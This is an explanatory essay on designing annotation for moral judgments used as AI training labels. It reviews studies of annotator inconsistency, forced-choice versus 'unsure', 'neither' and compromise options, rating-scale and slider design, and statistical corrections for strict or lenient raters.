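The second dataset, PluriHarms, is closer to moral judgment, because 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another. One asked how to increase reactivity rapidly and the other how to maximise power, but that hardly justifies a difference of 100 points.

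Ghafouri and colleagues also found that annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's classification of 18.6% of prompts. Filtering for consistency may therefore make a dataset stricter as well as cleaner. Part of the link could be arithmetic, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward models. They also make the more modest suggestion of repeating a small subset of items, which would at least let a developer measure the problem.

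### Repeating the same moral choices

In two studies reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their details to make the repeats harder to notice. The studies recruited 30 and 82 people, but many dropped out, so the results come from the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

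The researchers defined stability as the share of repeats in which a person chose the patient they picked more often. A person who picks the same patient in eight out of ten repeats is 80% stable, and the lowest possible figure is 50%. Average stability was about 99% on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and lower on controversial pairs, where neither patient received 75% of the choices. Boerstler and colleagues report that people changed their answers on controversial cases around 10–18% of the time on average. For the four pairs that met the 75% definition, the rate was between 10% and 14%. These are percentages of answers, not of people. In the second study, only five of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

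One pair divided the second group almost evenly. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years for a kidney. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependents and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards. Participants chose A 52.9% of the time and B 47.1%, yet individuals repeated their usual choice 86.4% of the time on average. If everyone had chosen at random, the total would also have been near 50/50, but individuals would have repeated their usual choice only about 59% of the time on average over 20 choices. The split therefore came mostly from different people favouring different patients.

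By a rough calculation, individuals' changing answers account for about 39% of the variance, or spread, in the choices, and differences between people account for the other 61%. The variance of a two-way choice is p(1 − p), where p is the share of choices that go to one option. For all the choices together, this is 0.529 × 0.471 ≈ 0.249. For one person with stability s, it is s(1 − s). Stability averaged 86.4% with a standard deviation of 14.4 percentage points, so the average of s(1 − s) across people is about 0.097, or 39% of 0.249. A distributional label of 53/47 would combine these two sources of variance. Boerstler and colleagues add that, with such a narrow margin, the changing answers make it hard to say that the group preferred A.

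Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On this pair, people spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on answers that matched it. Participants in the second study also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials.

Close calls are a better explanation. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail and used the weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. On controversial pairs, people were more stable when the gap between the scores was larger (a correlation of 0.43). People may have found the close pairs difficult, or they may have been indifferent and so had no reason to pick the same patient every time. Participants couldn't indicate which it was because they had to choose a patient. Some other kidney studies include an undecided option.

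Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. The difference is small, but some of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, the resulting models agreed on only 88.6% of pairs.

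Kidney allocation is a narrow topic, and both groups were small. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave a larger group of 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then repeated them six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", with "Neither" in the middle.

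On average across the six dilemmas, 49% of participants changed their rating the second time. About half of them stayed on the same side of the scale, but 14% of all participants switched sides and another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. The share who switched sides ranged from 8% to 20% by dilemma, and 54% of participants switched on at least one. When developers retest annotators on a scale, they should count these switches separately, because moving from 6 to 7 doesn't change the verdict.

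In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. Helzer and colleagues found the same correlation in an earlier study, in which people answered yes or no to five dilemmas twice, at least eight days apart. The researchers described those judgments as highly consistent. Yet with the same correlation, about one in seven of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants switched sides on a typical dilemma, which is a lot if each person's single answer will become a label.

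Judgments about sacrificial dilemmas don't appear unusually unstable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared them with responses to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how far they agree with general moral statements. The questionnaire's five parts had retest correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and 0.46 to 0.75 in another. Tests of moral reasoning had retest correlations of 0.44 to 0.72.

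### Telling a change of mind from noise

If someone changes a verdict after thinking of a better reason, the new verdict is probably the one to keep. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether such reasoning explained the changes in their study by inviting participants back for a third round, and analyzed the responses of 241 people. They expected reasoned changes to last, but people who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it in the third as people who hadn't. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and they made about 17% of the changes between the first two rounds. The test isn't decisive, because someone who is still thinking a problem through might also change their mind twice, but together with the participants' own reports it suggests that most of the changes were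 not reasoned.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for different kinds of change in a larger kidney study. They analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions, and found that participants went against their usual choice 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. For each session, they also fitted a model to estimate which details a person relied on. They then divided participants at the median twice, by how stable their answers were and by how stable their models were:

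| Answers | Models | People | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied increasingly on the details they considered most important. |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They also simplified, but started by using more details. |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept using many details in much the same way. |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They used many details and kept changing how much each one mattered. |

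People who simplified may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a developer should prefer their later answers. Or they may have tired of comparing eight details about each patient, and the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from choices alone which explanation is right.

People with unstable answers were also harder to model. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model for each person, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people who were stable in both respects. Some of this error is unavoidable, because if someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will be wrong 20% of the time. But if the changes were only random, the error rate should stay roughly level over time. For the least stable group,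 it rose with the time since training in three of four tests, so at least some of these people's priorities seem to have shifted.

Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting reasons as well as choices. Suppose an annotator approves of the father in the first session and condemns him in the second. If the annotator explains that he could have talked to his daughter first, the second verdict deserves more weight. If the annotator can't say what changed, neither verdict is a better label than the other, and the developer needs a way to make the label reflect both.

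## Two options, a third option and compromise options

An annotator who is torn can't express it in a forced choice. Many researchers use the format anyway, and they have good reasons.

### What forced choice does well

Forced choice is quick, because the annotator only has to read two options and pick one. It also doesn't require annotators to use a scale in the same way. One annotator's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5, but both mean the same thing when they say that the father should have talked to his daughter instead of reading her messages. Forced choice also gets answers on hard cases, where many people would avoid choosing if they could. A dataset full of "unsure" is little help when a hospital has one kidney and two patients and someone has to choose between them.

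Researchers can also use forced choices to estimate how much each consideration matters when several conflict. Suppose people choose whom to spare in many pairs of accidents, where the victims differ in number, age and whether they were crossing the road legally. Researchers can estimate how much age counts without asking them directly, by measuring how often they spare the younger victims, averaged over the other differences. This method, called conjoint analysis, can handle many features at once if there are enough answers.

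### The Moral Machine dispute

The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, used this method to collect 40 million decisions from about 2.3 million people. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car that was about to kill someone, and decided whether it should stay on course or swerve and kill someone else. They tended to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They also favoured women over men, the fit over the unfit, and people of high social status over those of low status.

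Visitors had no way to say that the car should ignore such differences. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) randomly divided 2,352 people in the US and the UK into two groups and asked both how self-driving cars should be programmed. One group had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other group could also answer that the car should treat both equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment.

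These results are compatible. Someone may think that a car should ignore gender and still slightly favour women if a tie has to be broken. If nearly everyone has this slight preference, a forced choice between a man and a woman will produce a large majority for the woman. In the Moral Machine, where gender competed with eight other features, the preference for women was one of the weakest. A developer who used 87.7% as the weight of a soft label would be treating a tiebreaker as a firm moral conviction.

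Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine that the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean the public wanted self-driving cars to discriminate by race.

*Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) objected to the wording of the third option. The first two options contained the word "kill", but the third referred only to treating lives "equally". It could just as accurately have said that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording in a second study, in which the car would decide who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues point out that this reduced the share of people choosing the third option by 16 to 27 percentage points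 on half of the questions.

Gender wasn't one of those questions. With the new wording, 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore it, only about five points fewer than before. Support for ignoring age fell further, from 77.3% to 61.1%, and 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. Some of the change may come from the participants rather than the wording, because the second study used a different kind of sample.

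Awad and colleagues also argue that people could express indifference in the original experiment. Every pair of accidents differed in at least two ways, so someone who thought age shouldn't matter could ignore it and decide on other grounds. If millions of people had done so, the estimated preference for the young would have been close to zero. This is a fair defence of the method as a measure of average preferences, but an average near zero could also come from two groups with opposite preferences. Awad and colleagues accept that no individual could explicitly ask for equal treatment.

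The other evidence came from an optional page that users could open after 13 decisions, with one slider for each of the nine features. The age slider, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and users could place it in the middle to value both equally. Among 585,531 users, the most common position was the middle for gender, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and swerving versus staying on course. It was off-centre for the four strongest preferences, which were for humans, larger groups, younger people and those crossing legally. The two methods differed clearly only on social status, where users favoured people of high status in their choices but equal treatment on the sliders.

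The sliders weren't an independent check, because each one started at a rough estimate of that user's preference, based on the choices they had just made. Anyone who moved a slider too little would seem to confirm the original result. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only sliders that users had moved, but that still includes people who moved them only slightly. Random starting positions would have made a better test. Still, the result for social status shows that the starting positions didn't completely determine the answers.

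The two sides disagree less than it seems about gender and fitness, since equal treatment was the most common answer in both data sets whenever people could choose it. Their results on age are harder to reconcile. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted the car to ignore age, while most Moral Machine users wanted it to favour the young even when they could place the slider in the middle.

### What "equally" leaves open

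Even if everyone agreed that the car should treat people equally, a programmer wouldn't know what to make it do. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that what people want here is impartiality, meaning that the victims' personal characteristics have no influence on the decision. Impartiality only rules out certain reasons for choosing. The car also needs a decision rule:

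- Under inaction, the car stays on course and kills the woman.
- Under random choice, each of them has a 50% chance of dying.
- Under alternation, the car kills the woman this time and the man the next time such a case occurs.

All three rules are impartial, but inaction doesn't give the woman an equal chance of survival. In other cases, a single rule may not be enough. Suppose a car will kill a mother and her child if it does nothing, but it can swerve left to save the mother or right to save the child. Saving as many lives as possible requires the car to swerve but doesn't determine which way, so the programmer could add a random choice between left and right.

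Paulo and colleagues asked 102 people whom to save in three dilemmas, between a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. Each dilemma appeared three times, with inaction, random choice or alternation as the third option. Participants chose inaction 76% of the time, random choice 67% and alternation 61%. They chose one of these impartial rules in 90% of answers about gender and 74% about social status, but only 41% about age. In the rest of the answers about age, they saved the child.

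The sample was small, and some people may have chosen inaction because they object to steering a car into anyone, not because they wanted to be impartial. But the alternation option spelled out both killings, so the missing word "kill" can't be the only reason people chose a third option. The age result also suggests that some people who support equal treatment in general would reject a specific way of carrying it out.

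A question can specify what the car will do and still offer only two options. In their third study, Bigman and Gray had 993 people choose between a car whose decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die, and one whose decisions also depended on age, gender and status. People chose the first car in 89.9% of cases. Although this was also a forced choice, it let people choose a car that ignored personal characteristics.

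### Declining to choose a kidney patient

Participants in Boerstler and colleagues' study had to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) compared that design with one that let people decline to choose. Participants saw 15 pairs of patients, described by age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient from each pair, while another group of 62 could flip a coin instead. The second group chose the coin in 275 of its 930 answers, or about 30%.

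A developer could discard coin-flip answers or count each one as half a vote for each patient. McElfresh and colleagues tested whether either method would reproduce the results of the group that had to choose a patient. In that group, 83.4% of the votes went to the more popular patient in each pair. In the group that could choose a coin flip, the figure was 88.7% with coin flips discarded and 77.3% with them counted as half votes. Both differences were statistically significant, but the test didn't account for each person casting 15 votes.

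The figures also suggest roughly how the people who chose the coin would have voted otherwise. If the two groups were alike, apart from the coin option, the more popular patients would have received 83.4% of the second group's 930 votes without the coin, or about 776. They received 581. The difference of 195 votes is 71% of the 275 coin flips, so the people who chose the coin would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time. Many of them evidently had a leaning but preferred not to act on it.

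A close vote is a poor guide to which questions people would rather not answer, as two of the pairs illustrate:

| Pair | Votes when people had to choose | Votes when they could flip a coin | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 10 | 54 to 6 | 22 to 5 | 35 |
| Pair 11 | 43 to 17 | 41 to 12 | 9 |

When people could decline to choose, more than half did so on pair 10, compared with 15% on pair 11. With only the forced choices, pair 10 would look like an easy case and pair 11 like a controversial one. Pair 10 resembles group A, whose ten members all leaned the same way about the father without being sure.

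McElfresh and colleagues give an example of how forcing a choice between two options can do harm. Two patients who need a kidney are identical, except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose a patient, they overwhelmingly chose the one who drank less, but when they could flip a coin instead, most preferred to. A model trained on the forced choices would learn to deny someone a kidney because of one extra drink a week.

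To find out why people declined, the researchers compared five mathematical models. Each assumes that a person gives every patient a value based on the patient's features, and reaches for the coin in one of these situations:

- The patients' values are too close.
- The patients' values are very far apart, a counterintuitive possibility that the researchers included for completeness.
- Neither patient's value is high enough.
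- Both patients' values are high.
- Neither patient is clearly better on every feature.

In the first model, the score for choosing patient A is u(A) − u(B), where u is a patient's value. The score for choosing B is u(B) − u(A), and the score for flipping a coin is a fixed number, λ, which is higher for people who are more willing to decline to choose. The probability of each answer is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these powers for all three answers. Suppose λ is 1 and A's value is 0.5 higher than B's. The person flips the coin 55% of the time, chooses A 33% of the time and chooses B 12% of the time. If the gap in value grows to 2, these figures become 27%, 72% and 1%.

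In a second survey, 132 people each judged 40 pairs, with the option of flipping a coin. McElfresh and colleagues left out the 26 who never used the coin, then fitted the models to half of each remaining person's answers and tested them on the other half. The close-call model fitted best for 29 of the 106 people, the model in which both patients' values are high for 22, the model with a large gap for 11, and the model in which neither value is high enough for eight. The fifth model did not fit best for anyone. For the other 36 people, a neural network or a simpler standard model did better than all five.

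Twenty answers are too few to be confident about any one person's reasons, but the results count against the common assumption that people decline to choose only when the options are nearly equal. Someone might also flip a coin because it seems fair or because they don't want to "play God", and we can't tell which of these motives they had from the answer alone.

### Graded verdicts and graded menus

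The extra options discussed so far have mostly been ways to avoid choosing between two people. A developer can also add gradations to a moral question in two ways that are easy to confuse. A graded verdict lets people say how acceptable an act is, or how willing they would be to do it. A graded menu adds acts that lie between the original two.

Christensen and Gomila (2026), in *Rethinking Moral Judgment*, discuss an experiment with graded verdicts. Participants read dilemmas with only two possible actions and answered on a seven-point scale from "I don't do it" to "I do it". They answered quickly when they chose a number near either end and more slowly when they chose one near the middle. Christensen and Gomila interpret the slow answers as a sign of conflict. A rating of 4 did not represent a third course of action, because a person either pushes a man off a bridge or does not.

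The father could also choose an intermediate option, such as reading only the messages from the person he suspects or telling his daughter before he reads anything. An annotator can be completely sure that one of these is right. But if a developer records that answer as 0.5 on a scale from "read nothing" to "read everything", a model may learn that the annotator was unsure.

### Compromise in a war dilemma

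The best evidence that people want intermediate options comes from a dilemma about ending a war. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, told 1,745 US adults that country A was certain to defeat country B. A could fight only B's army, which would kill many soldiers on both sides, or bomb civilians to make B surrender sooner. Participants chose the combination of deaths that felt morally right.

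In one version, these were the five options, in millions of deaths:

| Soldiers killed | Civilians killed | Total deaths | Rightness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2.03 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.53 |

The last column comes from a formula that Guzmán and colleagues fitted to the participants' average answers. With slightly rounded estimates, it is:

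rightness = √(0.61 × civilians spared) + √(0.39 × soldiers saved)

The weights of 0.61 and 0.39 mean that participants valued civilians' lives somewhat more than soldiers'. Because of the square roots, each additional million lives saved in one group adds less to the score than the million before it. That favours saving some people in both groups, so the middle option has the highest score.

Each participant judged 21 versions of the dilemma with different numbers of lives at stake, in each of two rounds. In one round, the soldiers were conscripts and the civilians had opposed the war. In the other, either the soldiers had volunteered or the civilians had supported the war. The weight on civilians' lives rose to 0.80 when the soldiers were volunteers and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war.

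Across both rounds, 71% of participants chose a compromise at least once. Few of these choices look accidental, because about 85% of the people who compromised in a round did so at least three times. On average, they chose an intermediate option 58% of the time when one was available.

Their choices were also mostly consistent. A person is inconsistent if one choice implies that killing two million civilians to save three million soldiers is better than some alternative, and another implies that it is worse. Over 21 versions, participants could contradict themselves up to 152 times, and simulated people answering at random typically did so 61 times. In the round with conscripts and civilians who had opposed the war, 71% of participants never contradicted themselves. Among those who compromised in that round, 59% never contradicted themselves, and 92% did so at most seven times.

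Six of the 21 versions offered only the two extremes. In these versions, more people chose to sacrifice the civilians when doing so saved more soldiers per civilian. So forced choice can show how a group responds to changing stakes, even though it makes everyone who would prefer a compromise choose an extreme.

Guzmán and colleagues presented their results as evidence against Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, which holds that judgments against harming people come from fast emotional responses and judgments in favour of the greater good come from slower reasoning. Greene had suggested that the emotional response works like an alarm, and that its prohibition on harm can't be weighed against other values. Guzmán and colleagues inferred that people would choose only the extremes if the theory were right.

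Greene rejected this inference in a letter, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment does not deny that people can…* (2023), arguing that the theory leaves room for compromise. In *Reply to Greene* (2023), Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answered that Greene had missed their main point, that people's compromises were consistent with each other. They added that the later version of the theory Greene cited allows people to integrate feelings and calculations but doesn't explain how they would reach a particular compromise.

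Cosmides and colleagues go too far in treating consistency as proof that people weigh the two values. Someone who always killed half of the civilians would also be consistent, because that choice always maximizes the product of civilians spared and soldiers saved. This rule can't explain the overall results, since compromisers often chose extremes and participants on average saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But it could explain some individuals' answers. For collecting training data, it matters more that both sides accept that people make compromise judgments.

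A smaller study suggests that these judgments can shift under advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) gave 62 US military cadets a five-option version of the dilemma after they had worked with a human or robot adviser for three months. At first, 61% chose a compromise. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the cadets changed their answers. When the adviser recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed again. The human and the robot had about the same influence. Every cadet received advice, so the study can't show how many would have changed their answers anyway. The graded menu let Tossell and colleagues record partial shifts that a two-option question would have missed.

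Graded menus need checking too. In the table above, killing one million civilians and five million soldiers leads to six million deaths, the same total as killing no civilians, because Guzmán and colleagues rounded the numbers to the nearest million. Anyone who chose that option hoping to reduce total deaths would have been misled.

### Choosing the extra options

Sometimes a developer can avoid extra options by asking about each act separately. Annotators would first say whether it was acceptable for the father to read his daughter's messages, and then whether it would have been acceptable to leave them unread. The two answers can combine in four ways:

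| Reading the messages | Leaving them unread | What the annotator thinks |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Wrong | He had to read them. |
| Wrong | Acceptable | He had to leave them alone. |
| Acceptable | Acceptable | He was free to do either. |
| Wrong | Wrong | Neither course was acceptable. |

If there is only time for one question about which course was right, the developer should choose extra options to suit the case:

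- **"Unsure"** belongs in the question when the developer wants to preserve doubt and has a use for it. Anyone who chooses it should then say which way they lean, since the kidney results suggest that many people who decline to choose do have a leaning.
- **"Both acceptable"** is useful when morality may permit either course, as when a parent can reasonably be strict or lenient.
- **"Neither"** is useful when both courses may be seriously wrong. It should say "neither is acceptable", because a bare "neither" could also mean that neither course is better than the other.
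- **A compromise** belongs in the question when the people in the scenario could really carry it out. The option should describe the act and its costs, such as "Tell her first, even though she may delete the messages". Two patients can't share one kidney, so that question has no such option.

A coin flip is a decision procedure, so it shouldn't serve as the "unsure" option. Someone may be certain that a coin flip is the fairest way to allocate a kidney. "Treat them equally" also needs a decision rule. If one option mentions that someone will die, the others should mention any deaths they involve.

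These answers need separate buttons, not a shared one labelled "other" or "can't choose", because they call for different advice. If annotators thought both courses were acceptable, a model could tell the father that the decision is his. If they thought neither was, it should warn him against both and help him look for another. If they were unsure, it should admit that the question is difficult, and if they preferred a compromise, it should recommend talking to his daughter first. Counting each press of a shared button as half a vote for each course would turn all four answers into the same 50/50 label, and nobody could separate them afterwards.

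Extra options also make it harder to compare new data with older forced choices. A developer who needs to compare them can randomly assign some annotators to the two-option version and the rest to the longer one, as Bigman and Gray did, and as McElfresh and colleagues did. Comparing the groups will show which of the original majorities depended on the lack of another option.

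## Rating scales and sliders

On a rating scale, an annotator can record that the father was only slightly wrong to read his daughter's messages. But the developer has to decide how many points the scale has, what its ends mean and how people mark their answers. Survey researchers have tested these choices for decades, mostly with questions about personality, health and shopping, so their evidence applies to moral verdicts only by analogy.

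### How many points

Researchers often judge a scale by its reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences rather than measurement error. Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, had 3,434 Taiwanese pupils rate their career interests on scales with 5 to 101 points or on a continuous line. For interest in hands-on work, reliability rose from 0.63 with five points to 0.73 with seven, stayed between 0.76 and 0.80 from 9 to 20 points, and reached 0.84 with 101 points or the line. Across all six kinds of interest, the gains slowed at about seven or eight points. But only one group of classes used the five- and seven-point scales, so differences between groups may explain some of the pattern.

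In *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?*, Simms and colleagues (2019) found an earlier limit. They randomly assigned 1,358 undergraduates to answer a personality questionnaire using either 2 to 11 response options or a continuous line. Scores were less precise with two to five options than with six, but neither more options nor the line improved precision further. The scores' correlations with outside measures didn't follow the same pattern, so the less precise scales were not correspondingly less valid.

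Both studies used many questions to measure each person. A developer collecting moral verdicts usually uses many people to measure each act, so the number of raters takes the place of the number of questions. In Yang and colleagues' simulations with 200 people, replacing a three-point scale with a continuous line raised reliability from 0.81 to 0.86 when there were 11 questions, but only from 0.967 to 0.977 when there were 61. By analogy, if only the average matters, a developer with a handful of annotators per scenario has some reason to want a finer scale, while a developer with 60 has hardly any.

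Some researchers defend yes-or-no questions. Dolnicar, Grün and Leisch (2011), in *Quick, simple and reliable*, asked 148 Australian students whether 11 descriptions, such as "greasy" and "cheap", applied to six fast-food chains. The students answered yes or no, and a week later answered again on a six-point scale. The yes-or-no version took four minutes on average and the scale took six. About 70% of students called the yes-or-no version easy, compared with 45% for the scale. In a follow-up, other students answered twice in the same format, and 88.9% of yes answers stayed yes in both formats.

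That last comparison supports binary questions less than it appears to, because the researchers first converted the six-point answers to yes or no at the middle of the scale. It shows that people repeat the direction of their answer equally well in both formats, but it does not measure whether they repeat the degree. The follow-up was also small, with 46 students in one format and 35 in the other. Dolnicar and Leisch (2012), in *One legacy of Mazanec*, later found that yes-or-no answers were more stable and faster than answers on a seven-point scale. But DeCastellarnau (2017), in *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, concluded from a literature review that two-point scales usually perform worse than longer ones, except for three-point scales.

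The fast-food study also casts doubt on the common shortcut of collecting ratings and splitting them at the midpoint later. *Continuous and binary sets of responses differ in the field*, for example, counts slider answers below 5 out of 10 as "no". Dolnicar and colleagues looked for the cutoff that best predicted each student's yes-or-no answers, and it was the midpoint for only 59% of students. For another 21%, "applies a little bit" corresponded to "no". An annotator may likewise rate the father's act "slightly wrong" and still answer "not wrong" to a binary question. The 41% whose cutoff wasn't the midpoint probably overstates how many students really differ, because the researchers fitted each cutoff to one student's answers and some would miss the midpoint by chance. A developer who needs both a verdict and a degree should still ask for both.

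### Midpoints, words and examples

A midpoint lets undecided people answer without choosing a side. *QLiS*, which describes the design of a questionnaire for people with schizophrenia, points out that a midpoint may also attract people who would otherwise have chosen a side. An influential review by Cox, summarised in *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale*, recommended an odd number of points where a neutral position makes sense.

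Whether the middle of a scale is neutral depends on the scale's ends. A scale from "very wrong" to "very good" has a natural neutral point, for acts that are neither. A one-ended scale from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong" has no neutral point, and its middle means moderately wrong. DeCastellarnau cites evidence that one-ended scales are slightly more reliable and that some people avoid the negative half of two-ended ones, but considers the research too limited to support a conclusion. In the father's case, one advantage of a one-ended scale is that nobody has to decide whether "acceptable" is the opposite of "wrong".

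Another design asks people first to choose a side, then to say how strongly they hold to it. Some of the studies in DeCastellarnau's review found that this gave better measurements than an ordinary rating scale. It also records the verdict and the degree separately, so nobody has to guess which point on a scale separates one verdict from the other.

DeCastellarnau found evidence that data quality depends on how many of a scale's points have verbal labels and on how well the words match the numbers, but not on whether the points also have numbers, letters or symbols. People tend to agree with whatever statement they read, so "How wrong was the father's act?" is a better question than "Do you agree that the father's act was wrong?"

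Even a good label such as "very wrong" is vague, so a developer can add examples to show what the numbers mean. Examples at the ends of the scale give all annotators the same range. An example in the middle would standardise the ratings further, but it would also impose the developer's moral view. If the developer sets stealing a bicycle at 50, annotators can no longer disagree about how wrong it is, and they will probably adjust their other ratings to fit.

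### Sliders and buttons

Fine scales usually appear on screen as a line that people click or a handle that they drag. Angelike and Reips (2026), in *Measurement error is lower for visual analogue scales than for slider scales*, asked 222 people to mark given percentages on a line, so they knew the right answer. People who clicked missed by 2.72 points out of 100 on average, and people who dragged missed by 3.66. The researchers had disabled clicking on the sliders, so sliders that allow it may do better.

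A one-point difference between moral ratings on a 101-point slider is trivial. Some annotators in the PluriHarms dataset changed their answers by more than 30 points when they saw an equivalent prompt. People also round their answers, often to multiples of five, so the slider offers less detail than it seems to.

The handle's starting position is a bigger problem. If the handle starts at 50 and the annotator goes straight to the next question, the developer can't tell a considered 50 from a skipped question. People who do answer may also avoid the starting point. *Slider versus Likert scales* cites a study in which fewer people chose the middle of a slider than the middle of a row of buttons. The study's author attributed this to the handle starting in the middle. A line that stays empty until the annotator clicks on it avoids both problems.

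Sliders can also make people quit a survey. Angelike and Reips cite a web survey in which the odds of quitting were 6.9 times as high with sliders as with buttons, and the problem was worst among people with less education. Clickable lines seem safer, although the evidence is mixed. *Using Visual Analogue Scales in eHealth* describes a survey that lost 8.2% of its participants with clickable lines and 4.4% with buttons, but the lines relied on software that was slow to load.

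A developer who combines datasets shouldn't assume that ratings convert neatly between formats. According to research reviewed in *Slider versus Likert scales*, the step from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale does not correspond to the step from 0 to 20 on a slider.

### Why two people's "4" may differ

Suppose two annotators both give the father a 4 out of 7. One may have been comparing him with parents who nag, and the other with parents who beat their children. They may also understand "moderately wrong" differently or have different moral standards. And some people habitually choose the ends of a scale, while others stay near the middle.

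An ordinal model separates the act from the rater:

P(y ≤ k) = σ(τ_k − θ − b)

The left side is the probability that the rating y is k or lower. Here θ is the severity of the act, b is the rater's tendency to give high ratings, and the cut-points τ_k are the boundaries between neighbouring points on the scale. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. A low rating is less likely when the act is more severe or the rater tends to give higher ratings.

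In this example, a seven-point scale has cut-points at −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. Ana has b = −2 and Ben has b = 2. They rate three things the father might do. The most likely rating is the point whose interval contains θ + b.

| Act | θ | Ana: θ + b | Ana's likely rating | Ben: θ + b | Ben's likely rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads one message | −2 | −4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Reads every message | 0 | −2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
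| Posts the messages online | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Ana and Ben rank the acts in the same order, but Ana gives a 4 to the worst act and Ben gives a 4 to the mildest. For reading every message, the probability of a rating above 4 is 1 − σ(1 − 0 + 2), or about 5%, for Ana and 1 − σ(1 − 0 − 2), or about 73%, for Ben.

If Ana and Ben both rate all three acts, their average ratings are 3, 4 and 5, which puts the acts in the right order without any correction. Problems arise when different people rate different acts, as in most large datasets. If only Ana rates posting the messages online and only Ben rates reading one, both acts get a 4.

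### Correcting for strict raters

A simpler correction is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of spread. Ana's ratings of 2, 3 and 4 have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become −1, 0 and 1. Ben's ratings of 4, 5 and 6 also become −1, 0 and 1.

Standardising works only if the raters judged comparable acts. Suppose Ana had judged three assaults and rated them 5, 6 and 7. Standardising would again produce −1, 0 and 1, giving the mildest assault the same score as reading one message. The ordinal model can avoid this mistake if Ana and other raters have also rated some of the same acts. Those shared ratings show that Ana tends to give low numbers, so the model places the assaults far above anything the father did.

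The model also allows the steps between points to be unequal, whereas standardising treats every step as the same size. But in this form the model corrects only for raters who give higher or lower numbers throughout, and not for someone who uses mainly 1 and 7, which standardising partly corrects. A developer can correct for this by giving each rater separate cut-points, but estimating them takes many more ratings per person. For continuous answers, Yang and colleagues avoided dividing the line into categories by using a related model, in which the answer also depends on the difference between a number for the person and a number for the item.

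Both corrections can erase real moral disagreement. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether Ben's b of 2 means that he uses bigger numbers for the same opinions as Ana or that he takes privacy more seriously than she does. If he is stricter, a developer who trains on standardised scores, or on θ alone, loses that difference. Standardised scores can't be computed at all for an annotator who finds all three acts equally grave and rates each one 7, because the standard deviation is zero.

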